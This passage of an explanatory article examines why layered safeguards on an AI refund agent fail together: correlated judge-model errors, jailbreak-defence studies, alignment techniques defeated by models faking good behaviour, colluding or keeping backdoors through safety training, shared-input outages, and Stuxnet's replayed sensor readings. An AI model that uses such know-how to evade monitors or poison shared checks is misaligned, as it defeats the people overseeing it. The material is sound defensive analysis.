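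Yang then tested the checks on another team's public collection of 558 risky commands. The rule layer missed 431 of them, and the three Claude judges each missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, the judges' pairs with each other scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rule layer's pairs with judges scored 0.43 to 0.49, so they were still more independent than pairs of judges, but much less independent than on the main data, where they scored 0.86 to 1.10.

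Individual miss rates also varied considerably with the model version. Sonnet 5 missed 95 harmful actions in the main run, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run. However, Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with four for Sonnet 5. In 50 of 112 batches, requests for Opus 5 went to Opus 4.8 instead, and usually only the model name recorded with each answer showed the substitution. The difference between rule-and-judge pairs and judge pairs persisted through these changes, so it seems more reliable than any single miss rate.

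Nobody in the experiment was trying to evade the checks, so the figure of about two layers does not apply to a determined attacker. Someone who knows the text patterns can write an action that matches none of them, so only the judge could catch it.

### Three different questions about joint failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use an adversary, an automated search that adapts to each safeguard. They studied defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a chat model to comply with harmful requests, and they separated three questions that are easy to confuse:

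- Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past each safeguard, if free to reword them every time?
- Do two safeguards miss exactly the same text?
- How often does an attacker succeed against all the safeguards running together?

Two safeguards might both fail on the same request, but only when it is worded differently for each, and each would catch the wording that gets past the other. The answer to the first question would then be yes and the answer to the second no.

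The seven safeguards were two filters for unusual text, a guard model trained to recognise harmful content, two probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), an added instruction that encourages refusal, and a method that slightly alters a request several times and follows the majority of the responses. They protected Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, two 2023 models that are old and tiny by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about present-day systems.

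To test whether safeguards fail independently, researchers attacked Vicuna with 100 harmful requests. Excluding the guard model, which blocked almost everything, each pair of safeguards had a correlation between 0.49 and 0.65. When the researchers ran the same attack repeatedly with no safeguard, the requests that succeeded in one run tended to succeed in the next, with an average correlation of 0.620. No pair of safeguards exceeded this average by more than 0.026, and the three estimates behind it ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. The safeguards were not independent, but most of the correlation between them was also present without any safeguard, so it is not strong evidence that they share weaknesses.

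On the second question, one pair of safeguards had a correlation of 1.0 simply because neither blocked any of the 800 test prompts. Both let through whatever the unprotected model would have answered, as testing that model on the same prompts shows.

For the third question, the researchers attacked the assembled system. Without the guard model, attacks on the other six safeguards combined succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. The researchers had predicted 47%, by counting the requests that beat all six when attacked separately, so combining the safeguards gave less than half of the predicted improvement. With the guard model included, attacks succeeded 2% of the time, against 3% for the guard model alone. However, a different automated attack, with about a thirtieth as many attempts, got past the guard model 19% of the time.

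The errors in the other direction were worse. All seven safeguards together refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, but only 60 were refused by at least one safeguard running alone. The other 23 got an answer with any one safeguard in place but not with all seven. Some safeguards change the prompt or the way the model responds, so they can cause refusals in combination that none of them causes alone. If the separate refusals had been independent, at least one safeguard would have refused 81 requests. The separate refusals actually overlapped, and interactions between the safeguards made up the difference, so someone who saw only the total of 83 could wrongly conclude that the refusals were independent.

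### Do different models make different mistakes?

Two studies from 2025 found that language models share many of their errors. One of them, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Although neither company had announced any connection, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, so a customer would have gained very little diversity by using both.

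The 60% figure can't be used as the rate at which two checks both miss the same attack, because checks that can only pass or refuse always agree when both are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for chance agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

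A study of 130 models found that the mistakes of models from different developers became more similar as the models became more capable. It also found that judge models gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. A Qwen judge rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. All nine judges still showed this preference after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. If the refund company's agent and judge model are similar, the judge may be too ready to accept the agent's mistakes.

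Later studies found the same overlap in newer models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies how pairs of sentences were logically related and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

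The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Adding more judges with the same average correlation of 0.391 could never provide the equivalent of more than 1 / 0.391 = 2.6 independent votes. This figure is not comparable with Yang's equivalent layers, because Kohli's formula concerns averaging and Yang's concerns cases that every check misses.

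*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models answering legal questions. Their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Kohli's panel consisted of models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Yang's study comes closer to replicating the result on 2026 models. Its judges' misses still overlap heavily, but there are too few judges to tell whether the overlap is still growing as models become more capable, as Goel and colleagues feared.

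Some reported correlations are less alarming than they look. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. Some of this correlation comes from events that nobody could have predicted. If two good forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both are wrong by the same amount.

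Mixing model families seems to reduce shared errors only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained probes on 15 open-weight models to judge whether statements were true. The error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false statements that both accepted was only slightly lower for the mixed pairs, at 8.9% against 9.8%. Correlation accounts for about half of the joint errors, and the rest comes from the individual error rates, so choosing a more different partner may not help if that partner is less accurate. With a second type of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs, at 8.9% against 8.4%.

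They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models each accept both "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", they share an error, whichever statement is true. Counting such cases gives a minimum for the rate of shared errors. The refund company could try this on real requests that nobody has labelled. The method would miss every case in which both models are consistently wrong, which may well include the most convincing frauds.

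Adding a different kind of model can catch more errors than adding another of the same kind. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), five generative language models all misclassified the same 298 tweets. RoBERTa, an older type of model that classifies text instead of generating it, classified 182 of them correctly. This fits Yang's finding about the rule layer, though neither study shows that a different kind of check will always do as well.

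### Shared difficulty or shared design?

Two judges might miss the same refund because it is hard for any check, or because they learned the same blind spot from similar training. Eckhardt and Lee's theory shows that difficulty alone could produce the overlap, but not how much of it difficulty does produce. Researchers have tried to find out by measuring how hard each case is and then checking how much correlation remains. Their answers differ widely:

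| Study | How it measured difficulty | Share attributed to difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Yang | How often the other judges missed the case | 54% to 62% |
| Yang | The same, with the rule layer included | 32% to 48% |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed, Vicuna | How often the attack worked with no safeguard | 71% |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed, Llama 2 | The same | 34% |
| Kohli | How much people disagreed about the answer | 7% |

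These studies used different tasks and models, and Kohli's figure is a share of the lost accuracy, not of the correlation. The choice of measure also matters within a single study. Yang used the same actions and pairs of judges in both rows, but adding the rule layer to the measure lowered the result by 14 to 22 percentage points.

How difficult a case is depends on who is attempting it. Suppose every major language model learned from the same web pages to trust a certain style of forged receipt, and so approves the same fraudulent refunds. If researchers measure difficulty by how often other models fail, those refunds look hard, and they attribute the shared failures to difficulty. People spot the forgeries at once, so if researchers measure difficulty by human performance instead, the refunds look easy, and they attribute the same failures to design.

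In Yang's main data, the rule layer was no more likely to miss an action when the judges missed it. If those actions had been hard for every kind of check, the rule layer should have missed them more often too. This suggests that, at least in that data, the difficulty was mostly specific to judge models. It remains unclear whether the difficulty comes from reading an action for its meaning, which any such judge must do, or from similarities in how developers train these models.

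An experiment would have to change the design while keeping the cases the same, for instance by training several judges on separate data. Alotaibi and Ahmed similarly propose keeping their safeguards fixed and varying the underlying model. Goel and colleagues note the obstacle that nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to others without also making it less capable.

### Defence in depth for AI safety

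The same question arises for the methods developers use to make the models themselves safe. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) describe a shift from looking for one dependable technique to combining several imperfect ones, which engineers call defence in depth. They report that Google DeepMind appeals to the idea in its plans against misuse and that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. Combining methods is a natural response to a conclusion they cite from the International AI Safety Report 2025, that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs".

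Combining safeguards is attractive because ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion cases. Measurements of checks on agents and chat models fall between independence and complete overlap. Yang's four judges together were worth 1.65 independent layers when escalations counted as misses. If four checks each missed 10% of harmful actions and were together worth 1.65 layers, all four would miss 2.2% (0.1^1.65) of those actions, compared with 10% for a single check and 0.01% for four independent checks.

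Nobody has comparable measurements for the catastrophic failures that worry Dung and Mai. They instead asked which of seven adverse conditions could cause each of seven alignment techniques to fail. The conditions include sudden jumps in capability, models that learn early to fake good behaviour, collusion between AI systems, and developers who refuse to make the sacrifices that safety requires.

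| Technique | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | 5 |
| Training on ratings from an AI | 6 |
| Training a strong model with a weaker supervisor | 6 |
| Debate between AI systems before a human judge | 5, with 1 unclear |
| Adjusting a model's internal representations | 2 |
| Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains but does not act | 1, with 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification, which builds up skills from tasks people break down | 2 |

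The first three techniques require few extra resources and fit easily into current training, but they share five conditions under which they fail. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone carries a high risk. Debate and adjusting internal representations complement each other better. The only condition that clearly causes both to fail is a model behaving well in training but generalising from it dangerously. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to this condition, so combining them offers little assurance against it.

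This analysis is useful for finding assumptions that techniques share, but it can't show how strongly their failures correlate. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to fake good behaviour might still fail on different models or at different times. The entries are also the authors' own judgements, which they call exploratory, and some are inconsistent. In their table, they mark iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. Counting both would raise its number of failure modes from two to four and weaken their claim that it is among the techniques with the fewest.

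Dung and Mai accept that defence in depth, which combines several techniques, is better than relying on one, but they dispute how much safety a developer can claim from the number of techniques. Their analysis leaves out monitoring and other controls outside the model, such as the refund company's rule layer. They consider such controls promising because they work so differently from training. One experiment they cite illustrates the danger of going without such controls. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that three standard kinds of safety training could all fail to remove the same backdoor.

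## How can one bad input defeat every check at once?

Checks that work in different ways can still fail together if they depend on the same input. The refund company's rule layer, judge model and manager all rely on one policy store. If someone raises the automatic limit there from $200 to $2,000, a fraudulent $340 refund can get past all three. The rule layer passes it because it is under the limit, the judge model has the same limit in its instructions, and the decision point never sends it to the manager.

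### A fault tree for one refund

Safety engineers calculate such risks with a fault tree, which starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The tree for this example is small. The company pays a harmful refund if either

- the policy store contains a corrupted rule, or
- the rule layer, the judge model and the manager all miss the refund.

Assume that each check independently misses 5% of harmful refunds, that the store is corrupt 0.1% of the time, and that a corrupt store defeats all three checks. The share of harmful refunds that the company pays is then

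0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05³ = 0.11%

Without the shared store it would be 0.05³, or 0.0125%. A store that is right 99.9% of the time therefore makes the system nine times worse. Adding checks barely helps:

| Number of checks | Separate, reliable inputs | One shared policy store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.35% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.11% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.10% |

Adding the fourth check cuts the losses twentyfold if the checks have separate inputs, but only by about a tenth if they share a store. With the shared store, no number of further checks can bring the total below 0.1%. Halving the time the store is corrupt would bring the three-check total down to 0.06%. The beta factor, the share of each check's misses that come from the store, is only about 2%, so the company would hardly notice the problem by studying any one check.

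The percentages are invented, and a real corruption might defeat only some checks or some kinds of refund. The average also doesn't show when the losses happen. A store that is corrupt 0.1% of the time is corrupt for just under nine hours a year. Every harmful refund goes through in those hours, and an attacker who caused the corruption would know when to send the requests.

### Other inputs the checks share

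The policy store is only the most obvious shared input. The refund system has at least five others:

| Shared input | What depends on it | A fault that could defeat several checks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The agent, the judge model and any model that summarises cases for the manager | All of them trust the same style of forged receipt |
| Retrieved documents | The judge model and the manager, if both see the same search results | A false refund rule ranks near the top |
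| Clock | Time limits on approvals and policies, and the deletion of old nonces | The clock goes back a month, so a used approval looks current after its nonce has gone |
| Identity service | Every check on who is a manager or an administrator | An attacker's account appears as a manager's |
| Sensor feed | Every check on whether the customer returned the machine | A warehouse scanner records an empty box as a coffee machine |

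If each of these five inputs were wrong 0.1% of the time, and each could defeat all three checks, the company would pay about 0.51% of harmful refunds, even with a perfect policy store. That is 41 times the rate with three independent checks.

Backup copies of a shared service may not remove the dependence on it. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* describes an outage that began with maintenance on a database used by the service that authenticates users and internal systems. The database had two read replicas, which are copies that answer queries, and the maintenance made both fail at once. At the outage's peak, 75% of ChatGPT requests failed.

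A shared sensor feed can defeat both a backup and the people supervising it. Google Cloud (2026) reported that a UK data centre lost its main electricity supply on 20 October 2026, when staff had already disconnected the second supply line for repairs. Two controllers, one active and one on standby, were supposed to start the diesel generators, but both ran the same logic and read the same voltage sensors. Those sensors were on the utility's side of the open circuit breaker, so they correctly detected electricity on a line that no longer reached the building, and neither controller started the generators.

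The staff then tried to switch the building to another supply remotely, but the control system blocked them because of the same reading. The batteries ran out before the staff could finish the switch by other means. The main disruption lasted just over six hours. Google then changed the logic to check the breaker's position as well as the voltage.

### What Stuxnet's operators could see

Stuxnet, a malicious program that an antivirus company identified in 2010, deliberately fed false readings to the monitoring systems at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructed two attacks from Stuxnet's code. Both aimed to damage centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but they hid the damage in different ways.

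The earlier attack raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, which strains their rotors. It took over the controllers of the plant's protection system, the industrial computers meant to isolate failing centrifuges and release excess pressure.

1. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings.
2. It played them back in a loop to the plant's own control program, which kept running but no longer controlled the valves. The control-room screens and alarm software received the same false readings.
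3. It closed valves so that gas could enter the affected groups of centrifuges but not leave.
4. It kept the relief valves shut. Separate pressure controllers operated these valves, so the recording alone was not enough. Langner infers, with some uncertainty, that the attack changed the sensors' calibration so that these controllers would interpret any pressure as normal.

This attack combined poisoning, replay and common-cause failure. The altered calibration was poisoned data, the 21-second loop was a replay, and the operators' screens, the alarms and the control program all depended on the infected controller. A nonce in each reading, checked by a computer outside the controller, could have exposed the loop but not the altered calibration, which produced readings that were fresh but wrong.

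The later attack changed the speed of the rotors, which normally spun at 63,000 revolutions per minute. One run raised the speed to 84,600 for 15 minutes, and the next, about a month later, slowed the rotors almost to a stop and then sped them up again. A common account, repeated in Communications of the ACM, is that Stuxnet recorded rotor speeds too and played them back. Langner found no recording in this attack. The code suspended the plant's control program, which normally updated the speeds in the controller's memory. Any screen that read this memory would have kept showing the last value from before the attack, which would have looked right because the speed was normally constant.

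The two attacks therefore affected different monitors:

| Monitor | Pressure attack | Speed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room screens | Showed the 21-second loop | Would have shown the old speed, if they displayed speed at all |
| Software alarms | Received the loop | Would have received the old speed, if they monitored it |
| Plant's control program | Ran on the loop | Did not run |
| Pressure controllers | Probably misread the pressure | Not attacked |
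| Protection system | Under the attacker's control | Still able to isolate broken centrifuges |
| People in the centrifuge hall | No obvious sound to warn them | Could have heard the speed change without ear protection |

In the speed attack, the protection system could have isolated a broken centrifuge even though the speed display was wrong. Operators would have seen many machines break at once, but they would not have learned why from the displayed speed. The sound in the hall was a better check on speed because it did not pass through the controller.

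Langner's evidence shows what the code was designed to do, but it is much weaker on how much damage the code did, because nobody outside the plant knows how many controllers were infected, and the centrifuges often broke anyway.

### A secret signal in the controls

In 2009, before the discovery of Stuxnet, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed what is now called physical watermarking, a way to detect replayed sensor readings. Ordinary detectors compare each reading with a prediction and raise an alarm if the differences are unusually large. Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking*, explain why these detectors fail against a recording of a plant in steady operation. The recorded readings have the same statistical properties as fresh ones, so they don't trigger an alarm.

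Mo and Sinopoli's remedy is to add a small, secret random signal to the controls, such as opening a valve slightly more or less than necessary. The signal works like a nonce because fresh readings must contain the plant's response to the latest random changes, and a recording contains only its response to old ones.

A simplified case shows both how this works and what it costs. Suppose each random change affects only the next reading. Let q be the variance of the random changes (their average squared size), b the strength of the plant's response, and σ² the variance of ordinary noise in the readings. The monitor knows the latest change, subtracts its expected effect from the reading and measures how much the remainder varies:

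- fresh readings: σ²
- replayed readings: σ² + 2b²q

The extra variation has two equal sources. The recording contains the effect of an old random change, and the monitor subtracts the effect of a new one that isn't in the recording. But the signal also disturbs the real plant, adding b²q to its variation even when no one is attacking.

If b²q is a quarter of σ², a replay raises the variance the monitor measures by 50%. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the replay 27% of the time from 10 readings, and 89% of the time from 100. Doubling the variance of the secret signal would raise the 10-reading figure to 52%, but would also double the disturbance to the plant. Faster detection therefore means less precise control or more work for the equipment. At Natanz this might have been a serious drawback, because even a slight rise in pressure could make enrichment less efficient.

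Watermarking also depends on generating the random signal where the attacker can't read it. Stuxnet had taken over the controller, so it could have read random numbers generated there and perhaps faked the right response. A separate computer would have to choose the signal and check the readings. The method might then also have exposed the altered calibration, because a sensor that always reports normal pressure doesn't respond to the random changes.

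### Three bad files

Bad data can also spread to every copy of a system without an attacker. In each of three large outages, a company sent faulty data to machines that all handled it badly.

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs deep inside Windows. The company updates Falcon's detection rules through data files, without changing the program itself. On 19 July 2024 it released a file with a rule that needed 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, it read invalid memory and Windows crashed.

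CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how a faulty rule got past the company's checks. The tool that engineers used to write rules and the validator that checked them both relied on a definitions file that gave the number of inputs as 21. The validator therefore approved a rule that needed a 21st input. Earlier tests had not revealed the mismatch because the test rules accepted any value in the 21st field without reading it.

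The faulty version of the file was timestamped 04:09 UTC and its replacement 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024). In those 78 minutes, the faulty version reached enough machines to disrupt airlines, banks and healthcare services. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* puts the number of affected Windows machines in the millions. A backup Windows server with the same version of Falcon and the same file would have crashed too. Linux and macOS machines do not use the file and had no trouble, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. Withdrawing the faulty version did not repair computers that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of Windows machines running Falcon to be back online.

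Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 is closer to the refund example, because the bad data was a policy. Google's decision point, Service Control, checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's usage limits. Every region runs its own copy with its own database. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduced Google's incident report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). According to the report, someone added a policy with blank fields, and the databases copied it worldwide within seconds. Each region's Service Control read the blank fields and crashed repeatedly.

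Google had released the faulty code one region at a time two weeks earlier, but this did not help because the code ran only when a policy of that kind arrived, and the policy arrived everywhere at once. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty part within 40. In the largest regions, so many copies of the software restarted together that they overloaded the database they all depended on, which delayed full recovery there by up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The outage also took down Google's status page, which delayed the first public notice by about an hour. Some customers' monitoring failed too because it ran on Google Cloud. Ventrata had trouble with its online orders and payments. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) lists the incident as lasting 7 hours and 27 minutes.

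Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. Its bot-detection model reads a file listing the features it uses to tell people from automated visitors. A change to database permissions made a query return duplicate entries, which pushed the file from its usual 60 or so features past the software's limit of 200 (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare regenerated the file every five minutes and sent it to every machine on its network.

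At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so some files were good and some were bad. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. After about three hours, they stopped distributing new files and went back to an old one. By then the outage had disrupted X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many other services, according to ThousandEyes (2025).

Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software at the time. The newer one returned error pages. The older one kept working but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots also blocked many people. Both versions read the same file, so having two changed the type of failure but did not prevent it.

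### What the companies changed

All three companies added protection against malformed data. CrowdStrike's program now checks that an input exists before reading it, and its validator no longer assumes the program will supply every input a rule uses. CrowdStrike also introduced staged releases and gave customers more control over when they receive updates. Google promised to spread policy data gradually. Cloudflare promised to check its own files as strictly as data from users and to add more emergency switches.

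Google also plans to make Service Control "fail open", so requests will go through if a check breaks. That is sensible for many usage limits, where a missing check does less harm than a worldwide outage. Failing open would be dangerous in the refund system, because an attacker could get past the fraud check by crashing it. Denying requests after a failure, as Joshi and colleagues' prototype does, protects the money but lets one bad policy stop every refund.

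None of the three companies attributed its outage to an attack, and most of the damage came from services stopping. The outages show how quickly bad data can spread, but they provide little evidence of how often deliberate poisoning succeeds. A poisoned policy would probably have no blank fields or missing inputs. A refund limit of $2,000 would pass most of the new checks and cause no crash for engineers to investigate. Cloudflare's older software is the closest example, because it kept making decisions after its data had gone wrong. But the visitors it blocked had a reason to complain, and customers who received refunds they were not owed would be less likely to do so.

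### Shared failures in AI services in 2026

A similar failure hit Google's Gemini models on 27 February 2026. In an explanation reproduced by Pingoru (2026), Google attributed it to a configuration change to a safety-filtering service that supports all Gemini models. Requests to several models failed at higher rates for about two hours. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026) adds that products built on Gemini, including Google's own customer-support agent, also had problems until engineers reversed the change. If the refund company had used one Gemini model for its agent and another for its judge, both could have failed together because they relied on the same safety filter.

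Using models from different companies would avoid that dependence, but the companies may share others. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026, an overlap that Walker (2026) called unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that a failure at its Memphis data centre had also affected "compute partners", but did not name them. OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation of a common cause, so the overlap may have been a coincidence. Outsiders could not tell because none of the companies had published enough detail about the infrastructure it relied on. A refund company that kept a second vendor's judge model as a backup would have the same difficulty finding out whether the two models could fail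 together.

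## How can safeguards be kept from sharing a cause?

The refund company can't find every dependence its checks share, and vendors won't tell it about all of them. But for each likely shared cause of failure, it can set up another safeguard that would still stop a bad refund.

### Checks that work in different ways

The measurements of rule layers and judges suggest that a second judge model from another vendor is a weak check, though an easy one to add. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists six things that two AI components can share: training data, the model they descend from, the vendor's training procedure, the surrounding tools, the method of checking and the standard they check against. Switching vendors changes the training procedure and, in part, the model they descend from. Both vendors probably still trained on much of the same public text. Ghanem cites an analysis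 of about 331,000 programs written by nine language models, in which at least 62% were vulnerable and the models made broadly the same errors.

A coded rule adds a safeguard that works by a different method. A rule that no refund may exceed the price paid blocks every larger refund, however convincing the customer's story, as long as the recorded price is right. But it doesn't detect forged photos, and engineers have to write and maintain a new rule for each kind of fault they want to cover.

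Ghanem also proposes a simple ratio for testing whether a check is independent of the system it checks:

miss rate on that system's own mistakes / miss rate on mistakes planted by someone else

If the judge model misses 20% of the refund agent's harmful proposals but only 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2, and the two models probably share a blind spot. A ratio of 1 suggests independence. The planted cases have to be about as hard as the agent's own, or the ratio will partly measure difficulty. Ghanem claims more broadly that AI systems that build, defend and test software fail together when they share these things. He calls this a hypothesis because nobody has yet measured it across all three roles.

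A manager is also a different kind of check, but only if they haven't read the judge model's verdict. To keep the two opinions separate, the company would have to hide the verdict until the manager has recorded a decision. This takes longer because the manager can't skip the easy cases.

### A second source of policy

In the earlier fault tree, three checks that each missed 5% of harmful refunds shared a policy store that was corrupt 0.1% of the time, and the company paid 0.11% of harmful refunds. Suppose one of the three now reads its rules from a second store, which different people run and which is corrupt equally often. The share paid falls to

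(0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05²) × (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.018%

This is about a sixth of the earlier figure and not far above the 0.0125% for checks with perfect inputs. But the calculation assumes the stores go wrong independently. If the second store copies the first every night, a false limit of $2,000 in the first will be in both by morning.

Keeping the stores separate means making every legitimate change twice. The stores disagree between the two edits, and the safest response is to send the affected refunds to a manager. This adds some work, but an unexpected disagreement is also a useful sign that someone may have tampered with a store.

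Two independent stores can still contain the same bad rule if the company wrote the wrong policy. As Ghanem points out, a mistake in the specification passes every check that compares actions with the specification. The finance department could instead compare the number of coffee machines refunded with the number returned to the warehouse. That comparison doesn't use the refund limit, so a false limit can't affect it. It would work only after some money had gone, so it could limit the loss but not prevent it.

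### Two people to approve a change

The decision point can enforce dual control by loading only policies that two administrators have signed. An attacker would then have to steal two keys, and a dishonest administrator would need a colleague who colludes or signs without checking the policy.

When two administrators must sign each change, one of them is more likely to be careless than malicious. If each independently misses 20% of bad changes, both will miss only 4%. If the second signs whatever the first has signed, 20% still get through. Their checks are also not independent if they rely on the same AI-written summary of the change.

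The second administrator needs some evidence from a source other than the first administrator. For example, software could run last month's refunds through the old and new policies and list every decision that changes. If nine of 3,000 decisions change and all nine concern one customer, an exemption for "priority business customers" no longer looks like an ordinary commercial decision. This would miss an exemption for a customer who had no refunds last month.

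Dual control also slows urgent repairs, since two people have to be available, even at night. Letting any two of four administrators sign makes this easier, but it gives a thief more keys to choose from.

### A small release first

The company can apply a new policy to 5% of refunds before applying it to the rest. If it handles 1,000 refunds a day, the new policy covers 50 of them. If the policy blocked every refund it covered, the problem would be obvious within the hour, and the other 950 refunds would be unaffected.

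A rule that allows too much takes longer to detect. Suppose 4% of refunds normally go to a manager, and a false limit of $2,000 reduces that to none. Even under an untampered policy, there is a 13% chance that none of 50 sampled refunds would go to a manager. After three days and 150 refunds, that chance falls to 0.2%, so the company could be fairly sure that something was wrong. But it would have to be tracking the share of refunds sent to a manager, and a backdoor would stay hidden if nobody used the trigger during the trial.

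The staged release has to include policies and data files as well as software. Google's outage showed the danger of staging only the software. The company should also choose the 5% at random and keep the choice secret, or an attacker could avoid the refunds the company is watching.

If the trial goes badly, the company needs an earlier version to return to. It can publish that version under a new epoch so that old permissions stay revoked. The version is "known good" only for the faults someone has checked for. If the poison entered two versions ago, the previous version contains it too. Testing several stored versions takes work, but it is easier to do in advance than during an outage.

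### Testing the whole system with a shared fault

The test of about 460 harmful refunds can show that the joint miss rate is below 1%, but only for conditions like those on the day of the test. If the policy store is healthy that day, the test doesn't measure what happens when the store is unhealthy.

The company should therefore also break shared inputs on purpose in a test copy of the system. It could raise the limit to $2,000, set the clock back a month or add a false rule to the search results, then count how many checks still stop the $340 refund. Ghanem suggests a similar test using "canaries", harmless items that the company plants in a shared source to see which components they affect.

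A full test of six shared inputs with 460 cases each would take 2,760 runs. Software could do its part quickly, but the manager would need 230 hours at five minutes per case. Most of the tests can be much shorter, because a fault that defeats every check will show up in the first few cases. The company should also include honest refunds and run all the checks together, since Alotaibi and Ahmed found harmless requests that only the combined safeguards refused.

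### Loosen slowly, tighten at once?

A common rule for policy changes is to loosen slowly and tighten immediately. Two approvals and a staged release would then apply only to changes that permit more. The argument for this rule is that refusing an action creates no new security risk. Goujon's AAM/5C model similarly blocks any autonomous action that lacks explicit authorisation.

The argument is sound for preventing theft but weaker for everything else the company wants from the system. Noor and Jiang's experiment showed that one over-broad rule can block most legitimate tasks of the same kind. If restrictions skip review, an attacker who wants to disrupt the company will try to trigger them. Restrictions can also do damage without an attacker. CrowdStrike's faulty file contained a new detection rule, which is a kind of restriction, and CrowdStrike sent it to all customers at once.

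Some refusals are also dangerous. A rule that blocks every action in the payment system would stop the agent from cancelling a fraudulent payment. And it is not always clear whether a change tightens or loosens a policy. Version 42 of the refund policy lowered the automatic limit but relaxed the judge model's instructions, so a company that treated it as stricter would have released a more lenient judge without review.

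A better version of the rule would let an urgent restriction take effect at once but send the affected refunds to a manager instead of refusing them. The restriction would expire after a day unless a second administrator confirmed it. If a tenth of the company's 1,000 daily refunds were for coffee machines, a false restriction on them would cause up to 100 extra reviews a day, and no honest customer would lose a refund because of it. The company would still need a way to stop all payments in an emergency, such as fraud on a scale that overwhelmed the manager.

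### When a check breaks or raises a false alarm

Failing closed means refusing requests when a check is unavailable. This prevents an attacker from getting past the fraud check by crashing it, which failing open would allow, but it also makes every check a possible cause of an outage. If each of four checks is unavailable 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one is unavailable about 0.4% of the time, and all refunds stop for about 35 hours a year.

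During an outage, the company could pay refunds below $50 automatically, up to a total of $5,000, and send the rest to a manager. An attacker who crashed the fraud check could then steal at most $5,000 through the automatic route. The software that keeps the running total must not depend on the service that failed, or the limit will fail along with the check.

Even a check that works sometimes refuses honest customers. Suppose the company receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its existing checks miss four of those. A new check catches two of the four and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 honest requests, or 99. The company stops two bad refunds but inconveniences up to 99 honest customers. If the check sends these cases to a manager instead, the reviews take about eight hours at five minutes each. That may be worthwhile for a $10,000 refund but probably isn't for a $340 one.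 Each additional check is less worthwhile, because there are fewer harmful refunds left to catch but just as many honest ones to flag.

### Splitting the training data

A separate policy store doesn't help if the poison is in the judge model's training data, but redundant models can, and they can come with a mathematical guarantee. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divided the training data into separate parts, trained one model on each part and took the most common answer. A hash of each example determines its part, so adding other examples can't move it. Inserting or deleting one example therefore affects only one model and changes at most one vote.

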